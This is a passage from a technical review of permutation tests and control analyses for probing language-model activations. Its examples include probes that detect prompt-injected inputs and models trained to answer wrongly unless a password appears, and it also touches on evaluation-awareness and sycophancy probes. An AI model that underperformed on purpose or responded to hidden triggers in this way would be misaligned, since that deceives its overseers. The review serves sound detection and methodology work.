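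They then looked for links between body size and the thickness or area of the brain's cortex in about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, four small regions showed significant links, but none remained significant when the shuffling was restricted to preserve family structure. Restricted shuffling can reduce power, but in simulations with this family structure the loss was only about one percentage point, so the four links were probably false positives. The loss can be larger in small studies. With 15 observations in five blocks of three, power fell from 48% to 35% when shuffling was restricted to within blocks.

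### Whole blocks and shuffles within blocks

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) calls these units exchangeability blocks and describes two ways to shuffle the data. Whole-block shuffling moves each block as a unit, which suits blocks whose members all have the same label. The blocks must be the same size, because the average of 30 prompts is less noisy than the average of five. Within-block shuffling swaps labels only between members of the same block. It suits blocks that contain both classes, and the blocks can differ in size.

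| Related data | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| Many tokens from each prompt | Labels of whole prompts |
| Many prompts from each template, with each template in one class only | Labels of whole templates |
| Many prompts from each template, with each template in both classes | Labels within each template |
| Several paraphrases of each request, all in one class | Labels of whole requests |
| A clean and a poisoned version of each prompt | The two labels within each pair |
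| Several paraphrases of each request, each in a clean and a poisoned version | The labels within all of a request's pairs together |
| Overlapping subsamples of one pool | Labels of the original prompts, before subsampling |
| Many checkpoints from each training run | Labels of whole runs |

Treating tokens as independent can greatly inflate the sample size. With 100 prompts per class and 500 tokens per prompt, an analyst has 50,000 activations per class. But if the correlation between tokens from the same prompt is 0.1, the class mean is only as precise as the mean of about 980 independent activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar problem with repeated measurements of the same prompts. For one measurement, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The researchers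 instead summarized each prompt, then compared prompts.

Templates matter because a small change in shared wording can have a large effect. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested GPT-2, a small language model, on completing sentences with the correct one of two names. Replacing one object phrase with another changed its accuracy by 85 percentage points. If all clean prompts used one template and all poisoned prompts used another, a wording effect would look like an effect of poisoning. Shuffling labels between the two templates would allow only two labelings, both with the same distance between means, so p would be 1 however many prompts the analyst generated.

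The same limit applies to any study with few stimuli. *Channel-Specific Stimulus Sensitivity, Reliability, and Complementarity of Multimodal Wearable Sensing* compares people's physical responses to 20 video clips from four categories. The researchers averaged the responses to each clip and shuffled the category labels among the 20 averages. More viewers would make each average more precise but would not add any clips.

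The split between training and test sets should follow the same blocks, or a probe can succeed by recognizing a template it saw in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) applies this rule to an experiment that replaces the output of attention heads with an average from control prompts. The control prompts share no names or sentence templates with the prompts used to measure the effect.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses within-block shuffling to compare attention heads that retrieve information from long texts with other heads. Because heads in one layer share inputs, it shuffles the "retrieval" labels only within each layer. This prevents a difference between layers from being mistaken for a difference between types of head. The test still assumes that heads within a layer are exchangeable, which is as doubtful as the same assumption about neurons.

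### Flipping signs within pairs

If every prompt has a clean and a poisoned version, the two versions share a topic and most of their wording, so their activations are not independent. Under the null hypothesis, either activation is equally likely to have come from the poisoned version. The analyst can therefore randomly flip the sign of each within-pair difference, as *SteerCheck* does, and recompute the length of the average difference. There are $2^{100}$ ways to assign the signs with 100 pairs, but only 32 with five. Because reversing every sign leaves the length unchanged, the smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 2/32 ≈ 0.06.

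Shuffling labels freely across paired prompts makes the test too cautious. If the two scores in each pair have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the class means might have a standard deviation of 0.063, while free shuffling produces a null distribution with a standard deviation of 0.14. With a true difference of 0.2, randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference detects the effect about 88% of the time, compared with about 11% for free shuffling.

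A sign-flip test assumes that the differences are independent between pairs and symmetric around zero. The symmetry holds if the two versions in each pair are exchangeable, but a mean difference of zero does not guarantee it. Differences from paraphrases of the same request are not independent. With 20 requests, five paraphrases of each and a correlation of 0.5 between differences from the same request, flipping the sign of each pair separately would give a false positive about 26% of the time in a test at the 5% level. Flipping the signs of all five pairs from a request together brings the rate back to 5%.

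### Subsamples that share most of their points

Drawing many subsamples from one pool also makes a dataset look larger than it is. Suppose an analyst splits 10,000 clean prompts into halves of 5,000 and draws many subsamples of 4,096 from each half, without replacement within a subsample. If a score has a standard deviation of 1, the means of the two halves differ by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/5000}$ = 0.020. Subsamples from the same half share most of their prompts, so their means vary much less:

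$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4096}\left(1 - \frac{4096}{5000}\right)} \approx 0.0066.$$

The subsample means therefore form two narrow clusters, typically about three standard deviations apart. A classifier with its threshold halfway between them can often distinguish the two halves, even though both are clean. Testing on held-out subsamples does not expose this problem, because they come from the same two halves and preserve the same chance difference.

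For pools of N prompts and subsamples of k, the typical gap divided by the spread of the subsample means is $\sqrt{2k/(N-k)}$. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier with a single score when the two pools come from the same distribution and their means differ by one standard deviation of chance:

| Prompts in each pool | Prompts in each subsample | Gap divided by spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
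| 5,000 | 4,096 | 3.0 | 93% |
| 15,567 | 4,096 | 0.85 | 66% |
| 31,134 | 4,096 | 0.55 | 61% |
| 31,134 | 100 | 0.08 | 52% |

### A classifier with perfect accuracy

Fay and colleagues trained a classifier on subsamples of this kind, using persistent homology to describe the shape of each one. Persistent homology links points within a threshold distance of each other and tracks how clusters merge and loops appear and fill in as the threshold grows. Each cluster or loop becomes a bar that runs from the threshold where it appears to the one where it disappears.

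They drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations from each class and summarized the bars of each subsample in 41 numbers. After removing highly correlated numbers, they trained a logistic regression on 70% of the subsamples and tested it on the rest. The regression distinguished clean from poisoned subsamples with 100% accuracy at every layer they tested in all six models.

The dataset from Abdelnabi and colleagues has 31,134 clean and 31,134 poisoned test examples. If Fay and colleagues sampled from all of them, overlap alone would typically give about 61% accuracy with one score. The classifier for Mistral 7B used four to nine numbers per layer, and nine independent scores could together reach about 80%. These figures are rough, because summaries of bars do not behave exactly like averages, but they are well below 100%. Overlap alone would give 99% with one score if each pool contained only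 about 4,500 prompts.

The examples are not fully independent either, because the poisoned set reuses about 6,000 injected instructions about five times each. If scores for examples with the same instruction had a correlation of 0.5, the typical accuracy from one score would rise from 61% to 65%.

The paper's tests with smaller subsamples are better evidence against overlap as the explanation. At the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, 30 subsamples of 100 activations per class were enough for perfect classification. With so little overlap, a chance difference between the pools would give only about 52% accuracy. Layer 1 was harder to classify and seemed to need at least 500 subsamples, so overlap could have contributed more there.

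Fay and colleagues ran same-class controls on the dispersion ratio and cosine distance but did not report one for this classifier. If a control split the clean pool in half and kept subsamples of 4,096, its subsamples would overlap more than those in the real comparison, which would raise the accuracy expected by chance from 61% to 66%. Reducing the subsamples to 2,048 would keep the overlap the same.

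A permutation test could relabel the original prompts and repeat the whole analysis for each shuffle. The analysis took about ten minutes per layer on four GPUs, so 999 shuffles would take about a week per layer. Dividing each class into seven groups of 4,096 with no prompts in common, and shuffling the group labels, would take much less computation. There are 3,432 ways to label the 14 groups, so a two-sided p-value could be as low as 0.0006. Prompts with the same injected instruction should stay in the same group.

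Even if the subsamples did not overlap, the classifier could label all of them correctly without being able to recognize an individual poisoned prompt reliably. If one score differs by 0.1 standard deviations on average between poisoned and clean prompts, it identifies a single prompt correctly about 52% of the time, but the mean score of 4,096 prompts identifies the group correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Fay and colleagues conclude that their classifier generally does better than linear probes, particularly in early layers. But the probes' accuracy of 87% to 99.5% at layer 1 was on a much harder task, because they classified single activations.

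Overlap is a more serious concern in the paper's second experiment, on models trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers generated 3,347 questions and recorded activations on a held-out part of them, with and without the password. Each condition's pool was therefore smaller than the stated subsample size of 4,096, so the subsamples must have been smaller than stated or contained repeats. If each subsample had contained 3,000 of 3,347 questions, overlap alone would typically give about 98% accuracy with one score. Using the same questions in both conditions probably reduced chance differences, but the perfect accuracy is still weak evidence without a control.

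### Shuffling whole training runs

A series of measurements from one source should also be randomized as a unit. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* describes a test of whether the resting brain replays a learned sequence, with measurements at many time lags. Each sign flip applies to all of a participant's measurements, which preserves the relations between lags.

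Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, apply the same principle to training. They trained four language models further on helpful responses, harmless responses or a mixture. At each saved checkpoint, they computed the same 41 numbers as Fay and colleagues for each of 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 prompts, drawn from a set of 250. Treating the subsamples as independent made the differences between objectives look highly significant. Malhotra and colleagues therefore averaged over the subsamples and compared objectives using the whole training run as the unit.

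The statistic U adds up the squared distances between the three objectives' trajectories over all checkpoints. With one run per objective, the test gives p = 1 whatever the data, because U includes every pair of runs and is therefore the same for all six ways of assigning the three labels.

They then ran three random seeds for each objective in three of the models. There are 1,680 ways to split nine trajectories into three labelled groups of three, and the paper gives the smallest possible p-value as 1/1,681 ≈ 0.0006. But U does not change when the group labels are swapped, so there are only 280 distinct groupings and the true minimum is about 0.004, which is still low enough for a useful test. Two runs per objective would give 15 groupings and a minimum of 0.067.

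In the first 50 training steps, the p-values were 0.998, 0.92 and 0.93. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the objectives are indistinguishable at this stage, but the p-values are suspiciously high. If the test worked as intended, three independent p-values would all be 0.92 or higher only about once in 2,000 times.

A likely explanation is that runs with the same seed resemble each other. The seed determined the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the data. If all three objectives used the same three seeds, each real group contained one run per seed, and the seeds' effects cancelled in the comparison between groups. Most shuffled groups have an uneven mix of seeds, which makes U larger. The seeds would then be blocks, and the analyst should shuffle the objective labels only within each seed. This allows 36 different groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.028.

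The paper claims that the objectives eventually produce distinguishable trajectories, but this claim concerns the end of training, which the extra seeds did not cover. One run per objective is not enough for a valid test, and the paper reports effect sizes instead. The largest differences are in a few of the 41 numbers, all describing loops, which differ by about 1 to 2 standard deviations between the most separated pair of objectives. The energy distances, which compare all 41 numbers at once, are "modest" and have wide intervals. In standardized units, the distances range from 0.31 to 0.55 for TinyLlama and from 1.02 to 1.35 for Gemma. An energy distance cannot be negative, so consistently positive distances do not by themselves show persistent separation, although Malhotra and colleagues cite them as a sign of it. Resampling the data from a single run also cannot show how much another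 seed would have changed the result.

Their evidence that activations reorganize early in training is stronger. They shuffled the order of the checkpoints and found that, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and objective, movement was significantly concentrated in the first third of training. Checkpoints from one run are not exchangeable, because each develops from the one before, so these p-values are hard to interpret. But the same early peak appeared with every seed in all three models they retrained.

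## What can a label shuffle not rule out?

A small p-value from a label shuffle is evidence that labels and activations are associated, but it does not identify the cause. Suppose that clean prompts average 300 tokens and poisoned prompts 330, with a standard deviation of 60 in each class. Shuffling the labels typically produces groups whose average lengths differ by less than 10 tokens, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produces a difference of 30. The shuffle therefore removes the difference in length along with any effect of the injected instruction. If the activations respond only to length, the real gap in activations can still exceed every shuffled one. The two distributions do differ, but the analyst would be wrong to attribute the difference to the instruction.

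If a researcher randomly chooses which prompts to poison, the original prompts differ between the classes only by chance, so a small p-value shows that the insertion changed the activations. But the insertion adds length, new words and perhaps unusual formatting as well as an unwanted instruction, and random assignment does not separate their effects. If the clean and poisoned prompts instead come from different sources, any difference between the sources could also have changed the activations.

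### Identifying training data without the model

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a model saw a particular text during training. Researchers who test such methods on large models rarely have held-out data from the same source as the training data, so they usually collect "members" and "non-members" separately. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate the two sets in eight published datasets with "blind" methods that never query the model. Most of these look only at which words a text contains. The blind methods did better than the best published attack on all eight datasets, including these five:

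| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at a 1% false positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at a 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |

In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 found 52.3% of the members, more than the best attack did. Narrowing the time gap to a month did not remove every such clue. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label that one conference's template puts in final manuscripts.

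The LAION-MI dataset was designed to remove such differences. Foreign captions were translated into English, and then a subset was chosen in which a classifier found members and non-members hard to tell apart on average. A plot of the two sets seemed to confirm the match. But a few captions still contained stray Russian letters, and outliers like these are enough to identify some members with confidence.

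On some datasets the blind method won by less than one percentage point, so the ranking there means little. But it scored above chance without any access to the model, so an attack's score on these datasets cannot show that the attack extracts anything from the model, although it may. A label shuffle would not have exposed the problem, because membership really is associated with dates and vocabulary. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers randomly split the training and test data.

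### A false grouping that passed three checks

Other kinds of resampling can also fail to rule out a confound. *Distance-based classification of samples of unequal sensitivity* (Vohl, November 2026) demonstrates this with simulated observations of pulsars, rotating stars that emit regular radio pulses. Each of the 180 objects had a pulse shape, a signal-to-noise ratio between 8 and 400, and a third property that was unrelated to shape but had a correlation of 0.71 with the signal-to-noise ratio.

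Vohl measured the distance between each pair of pulse shapes with dynamic time warping, which stretches and shifts one curve to fit another. He then sorted the objects into five groups with a standard clustering algorithm. Across ten simulated populations, the groups explained 25% to 45% of the variation in the ranks of the other property, even though they should have been unrelated to it.

The cause was noise, which adds to the squared distance between two observations just as it adds to the squared distance between group means. Faint objects have more noise, so they are far from all the others, including other faint objects. The clustering therefore sorted the objects largely by brightness, and the groups were also associated with anything correlated with brightness.

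Vohl then applied three common checks. The first two compared the original grouping with one from resampled data, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. Bootstrapping the objects gave a median agreement of 0.64, and adding fresh noise to each object gave 0.66. The third, a permutation test that shuffled the property 999 times, gave p = 0.001 in all ten populations, the smallest value possible with that many shuffles.

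Bootstrapping the objects and redrawing the noise both recreate the grouping by brightness, so neither removes the confound. The bootstrap draws each object together with its noise level. Redrawing the noise changes its values but not its strength for each object, so faint objects stay faint and move outwards again. The permutation test assigns the property's values to other objects, which destroys the property's correlation with brightness. Its null distribution describes data in which brightness cannot produce an association, so the real association looks extreme by comparison.

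More data made the false result look more statistically significant. As the number of objects rose from 60 to 480, the effect size stayed between 0.35 and 0.39, while the median p-value fell from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-39}$.

Prompt length could have a similar effect when activations are averaged over tokens. If each token adds independent noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, noise alone puts the averages for two 20-token prompts about 20 apart, but those for two 500-token prompts only about 4 apart. Clustering by distance could then group prompts by length. Noise does not always produce false groups, however. In Vohl's simulations, it also inflated ordinary Euclidean distances, but the real differences between shapes were large enough to prevent false groups under the same clustering algorithm.

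### Matching the inputs

The most direct fix is to choose inputs that differ only in the property of interest. Kale and Vishwanath used "clean twins", which are the same moments of the same tasks without the injection. The twins remove differences in position, but the attacks still contain more text, so a classifier that used only position and text lengths could still distinguish attacks from twins with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.75.

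Kale and Vishwanath also made look-alikes by replacing the attacker's request with a harmless notice and keeping the attack's formatting. In familiar applications, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes at the default threshold. They then trained a different classifier with both kinds as negatives, and these false alarm rates fell to 17% and 11%. The AUC against the twins rose from 0.87 to 0.98, and the change of classifier accounted for just under half of that increase.

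Each kind of matched example mainly corrected the confound it was designed for. With the classifier held fixed, adding twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but false alarms on look-alikes fell only from 96% to 89%. Adding look-alikes alone cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% and on twins from 57% to 37%.

Matching on length alone can leave a much larger confound in place. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studied probes meant to distinguish test prompts from ordinary user requests. The median length was 248 characters for the test questions and 113 for the user requests. Devbunova divided the prompts into 30 bins by length and sampled equal numbers of both kinds within each bin, which left 1,076 of each.

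Format still differed, because the test questions used rigid templates such as multiple choice and the user requests were free text. To separate format from purpose, Devbunova added user requests that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice or structured word problems, and conversational test prompts in free text. This made a 2 × 2 design:

| Probe's training data | Formatted tests | Free-text tests | Free-text requests | Formatted requests |
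|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted tests against free-text requests | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The numbers are the shares of prompts that the probe classified as tests at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. The first probe had learned to recognize format. Neither held-out accuracy nor a label shuffle would have revealed this, because the probe made almost no errors on the kinds of prompt it was trained on.

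Some rewritten requests accidentally included answers, which partly hid the format effect. Until Devbunova removed them, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

Devbunova interprets the second probe's success as evidence that it learned the purpose of a prompt. It may instead have learned to recognize four sources, since each kind of prompt came from its own datasets or rewriting process. In 4,096 dimensions, a plane can separate any two of four compact clusters from the other two, whatever the clusters have in common. The second probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary requests. Those prompts may resemble user requests, but the result does not suggest that the probe can recognize tests in general. Testing it on formatted and free-text prompts from new sources would be a better check.

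Matching the training data also does not make the test data comparable. Heidari and colleagues matched only the training pairs, and the AUROC in Nemotron's middle layers was about 0.3, whereas evaluation awareness predicts a value above 0.5. With 100 prompts per set, 0.3 is about five standard deviations below chance, so a two-sided label shuffle would find a highly significant difference. Some other difference between the test sets probably outweighed any effect of evaluation awareness, and the same kind of difference could have raised the other models' scores.

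### Shuffling within strata

If no new data is available, an analyst can shuffle labels within blocks, as in the previous section. Each block (or stratum) contains prompts with the same value of a confound. For example, suppose the confound is prompt length, and 80 of 100 clean prompts are short while 80 of 100 poisoned prompts are long. Suppose also that activations have an average score of 0 for short prompts and 1 for long ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and that poisoning has no effect. The expected difference between the poisoned and clean means is still 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

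If the analyst shuffles labels across all prompts, the shuffled differences are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a gap of 0.6 looks highly significant. If the analyst instead shuffles labels separately within the short and long prompts, every shuffled "clean" group still has 80 short prompts and every "poisoned" group 80 long ones. The shuffled differences are then centred on about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the observed gap is not unusual.

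*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. If $W_i$ is the stratum of prompt i, the test uses only permutations $\pi$ for which

$$W_{\pi(i)} = W_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The p-value formula stays the same. The null hypothesis is now that labels are exchangeable among prompts in the same stratum, even if the classes differ overall. The permitted permutations form a mathematical group, so the test still guarantees control of the false positive rate.

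The analyst can learn nothing from shuffling labels within a stratum that contains only one class. If every poisoned prompt were longer than every clean one, and prompts were stratified by exact length, each stratum would contain only one class. Shuffling would then change no labels, and p would always be 1. The analyst could separate the effects of length and poisoning only with new prompts or an assumption about how length affects activations.

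Few prompts have exactly the same length, so analysts group them into length bins, which can leave part of the confound in place. In a bin for 200 to 300 tokens, the clean prompts might average 230 tokens and the poisoned ones 270. If the score rises by one standard deviation per 100 tokens, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations remains within the bin. With 50 prompts per class, a test at the 0.05 cut-off would detect this gap about half the time. Narrower bins reduce the gap but leave fewer prompts from both classes in each bin. With several confounds, such as length, topic and position, almost every prompt may be in a bin of its own.

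Vohl tested a shuffle among objects of similar signal-to-noise ratio. The test accepted only about 2% of false associations due to brightness and detected 89% to 95% of real relations in which the property also correlated with brightness. But it also accepted 79% of associations that came from selecting objects by signal-to-noise ratio.

Holding one variable fixed can create an association between the label and another variable. Suppose each injected instruction adds 30 tokens to a document. If every prompt is held to 300 tokens, the documents in the poisoned prompts are 270 tokens long, while those in the clean prompts are 300. An analyst can avoid this by using the same documents in both groups and adding a harmless instruction of equal length to the clean prompts.

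### Weighted shuffles

The conditional permutation test avoids bins by making some shuffles more likely than others. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, start from the distribution of the label given the confound. In the running example, let $e_i$ be the probability that a prompt with the length of prompt i is poisoned. A shuffle that labels the set of prompts A as poisoned gets a probability proportional to

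$$\prod_{i \in A} \frac{e_i}{1 - e_i}.$$

Suppose a short prompt has a 20% chance of being poisoned, a long one has an 80% chance, and exactly one of them is poisoned. Their weights are 0.25 and 4, so the weighted shuffle labels the long prompt as poisoned 4/4.25 ≈ 94% of the time, while an ordinary shuffle would do so half the time. With the 200 short and long prompts above, the weighted shuffle would typically give about 80 of the 100 "poisoned" labels to long prompts, as in the real data.

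If activations are independent of labels once length is known, and the probabilities $e_i$ are correct, the real data and the weighted shuffles are exchangeable, so the usual p-value is valid for any statistic. The analyst often has to estimate the probabilities, and errors in these estimates can raise the false positive rate. Berrett and colleagues derive a limit on this increase. In the worst case, the increase is no larger than for the conditional randomization test, which draws new labels from the estimated probabilities instead of rearranging the existing ones.

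Estimating the probabilities requires labels and prompt lengths but no activations, so an analyst can use many more prompts for this step than for the test itself.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Berrett and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous data, no test of conditional independence can control false positives under every null distribution and still do better than random guessing against even one alternative. The method also corrects only for confounds the analyst has measured.

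### Classifiers that use only the text

A baseline that uses only surface features of the text doesn't require a list of suspected confounds. The analyst trains a simple classifier on features such as word counts, without activations, and compares its performance with the probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats two baselines. One always guesses the most common class, and the other uses the question's words and simple features such as its length.

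The baseline should be strong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the best of four baselines, which use single words, words with adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or length alone, all tested on the same cross-validation folds as the probe. The baseline also needs enough training data, because too little could make a probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.90 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.84 with 500.

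Such classifiers do well on many safety tasks. *False Sense of Security* (2025) used counts of words and word pairs to detect malicious inputs. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%, which was competitive with probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used probes to recognize responses that flatter the user or defer to the user's opinion. A word classifier's AUC was only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe's for one model and 0.03 to 0.08 below for the other.

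The larger gap shows only that something was easier to read from the activations than from word counts. That paper suggests that the gap reflects structure not recoverable from the text alone, which goes too far. A model computes its activations from text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle recover anything a probe can. The activations may also contain information about the user's prompt, while the word classifier had only the response.

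*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* subtracts the strongest baseline from the probe's peak across layers. Choosing the peak layer can bias this difference upward, although choosing the best of several baselines partly offsets that bias.

A probe and a word classifier can make the same number of errors for different reasons, so a tie between them does not show that the probe relies on words. Testing both on cases where words are misleading, such as the harmless look-alikes, is more informative.

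### Position in a chain of thought

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (November 2026) used a shuffle within strata to address a confound in the order of tokens. They recorded the activation at each token of a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. They then asked the model the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced its last activation with a recorded one. They labelled the recorded activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly, and "failed" otherwise.

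Probes trained to predict these labels for 25 tasks had an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B on questions they had not been trained on. But earlier tokens are more likely to be recovering, so a probe could score above chance by detecting how far along the chain a token is.

Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two control probes for each task. The origin control adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task by assigning one random label to each position in the chain instead of to each word. For the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, separately in each fold. This preserves the success rate at each position but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes, so a probe can predict the labels only from position.

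| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that probes can partly recognize positions. The within-position control scores only slightly above 0.5, so recognizing positions helps little with the real labels. The real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of task and model, although by only 0.04 for Qwen on a task about judging causes. The control probes were at a small disadvantage because they reused penalties chosen for the real labels, but this is unlikely to explain an average gap of more than 0.26.

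Some questions have many recovering activations and others few, and the shuffle can move a label from an easy question to a hard one. A probe that recognized only a question's difficulty would therefore also beat the within-position control. Testing on new questions does not prevent this, because signs of difficulty may generalize to them. Measuring the AUROC within each question would remove the differences between questions.

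Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested whether probes transfer better between tasks that require the same type of reasoning. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Results that share a task are not independent, so they shuffled the types among whole tasks. None of 100,000 shuffles gave as large a difference.

Near-duplicate tasks could also explain part of this result. Some tasks of the same type are versions of one puzzle with three, five or seven objects, and comparisons between these versions make up 12 of the 92 same-type comparisons. Even if probes transferred between versions as well as they work within a task, at about 0.80, these comparisons would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.06 difference.

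### Networks that have learned nothing

A probe can read exactly the intended property even if the model did not learn to represent it. A network with random weights also computes different activations for different words, so a probe trained on those activations can pass a label shuffle. Researchers repeat the analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights to find out what training contributed.

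*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The researchers create 100 random networks for each task, train a new probe on each, and count how many of these probes do at least as well as the probe on the trained network. They convert this count into a p-value with the same formula as for a label shuffle.

In the first experiment, probes on BERT, an early language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive. The trained model beat random guessing at every layer, with a large effect size, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks at any layer. The effect size relative to these networks rose in later layers, so the result does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment (see "What does it mean when a control finds no difference?").

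For parts of speech, accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only these layers did significantly better than the random networks. The effect sizes were also much smaller than against a baseline that always guesses the most common class.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, the vectors that represent input tokens, and randomized the layers after them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. This fell to about 38% by the end of the network with random layers. It rose slightly with the trained layers, ending about 25 standard deviations above the result with random ones.

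Such large figures can reflect modest gains in accuracy, because they are measured in standard deviations across the random baselines, whose results varied little here. The comparison also uses the same sentences or places for every network, so its p-value accounts for the choice of random weights but not the choice of inputs. Measuring the uncertainty from the inputs requires a separate method, such as a bootstrap over sentences.

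### Interpretable features from random weights

More elaborate methods can also give convincing results on untrained networks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active components, called latents, out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a recognizable concept. To check this automatically, they have a language model read texts on which a latent is active and write an explanation of what activates it. A model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activate the latent.

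In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of those models. They scored the explanations of 100 latents from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model, with a clearer gap in the smallest.

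Another control helps explain the overlap. Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring procedure therefore does not give every explanation a high score, and the random networks must have preserved some real information about the text.

The randomized networks mostly preserved the identity of individual tokens. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Latents from randomized networks stayed focused on one or a few tokens at every depth. The study shows that a high average explanation score is not enough to establish that sparse autoencoders have found learned concepts,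 but it does not show that they fail on trained models.

The similarity may not extend to other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from ones with random weights. A useful chess concept such as a fork does not correspond to a single token the way many concepts in language do.

### What each kind of randomization tests

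Researchers can randomize a network in several ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting which one they used, because each answers a different question:

| What the researcher changes | What stays | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, including the embeddings | The architecture, and a consistent vector for each token | Does the result require any training? |
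| All layers after the embeddings | The trained embeddings | What do the trained layers add to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers | All other trained weights | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| The checkpoint, by using a partly trained model | What the model had learned by then | When in training does the result appear? |
| The coordinates, by rotating the activations at random | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
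| The input, by replacing each token's vector with fresh noise | The trained weights | Does the result depend on the text? |

Random weights should usually have the same scale as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, and also tested Pythia's initial weights. On several measures, the networks with matched weights resembled the trained model more closely than those with the initial weights did. A researcher who used only the initial weights might mistake an effect of weight scale for an effect of learning.

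Randomizing a single block may also disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the property under study, because those layers were trained on the original block's output. A drop in a probe's accuracy at the block itself is therefore easier to interpret than a drop several layers later.

Rotation, like renumbering the neurons, leaves all distances unchanged, so it is useful only for claims about particular coordinates.

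### Does a match with a random network mean that the result is noise?

A random network preserves much of the structure of its input, so its output is not pure noise. In a simple model from Heap and colleagues, an input x is a mixture of a few active features. It can be written as x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of the features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. In simulations, the output of a random network with a nonlinear step still seemed to have this sparse structure.

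A probe that does equally well on trained and random networks may still be decoding real information about the text. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a network that preserves word identity also preserves much of the information about parts of speech. BERT's results therefore don't show that most layers lack this information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point and replies that what matters is how much the trained network improves on the random one. Random guessing is too weak a baseline for claims about learned computation, because beating it can reflect either information already in the words or something the model computed from them. The random network provides an estimate of how much comes from the words alone.

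The improvement over a random network is still an imperfect measure of learning. Suppose word identity alone gives the right part of speech for 90% of tokens, and a probe on a random network reaches this level. A trained layer might lose some information about word identity but use context to work out whether "run" is a noun or a verb. If its probe is also right 90% of the time, the improvement is zero, even though the layer has learned to do something the random network cannot. A test restricted to ambiguous words would reveal the difference.

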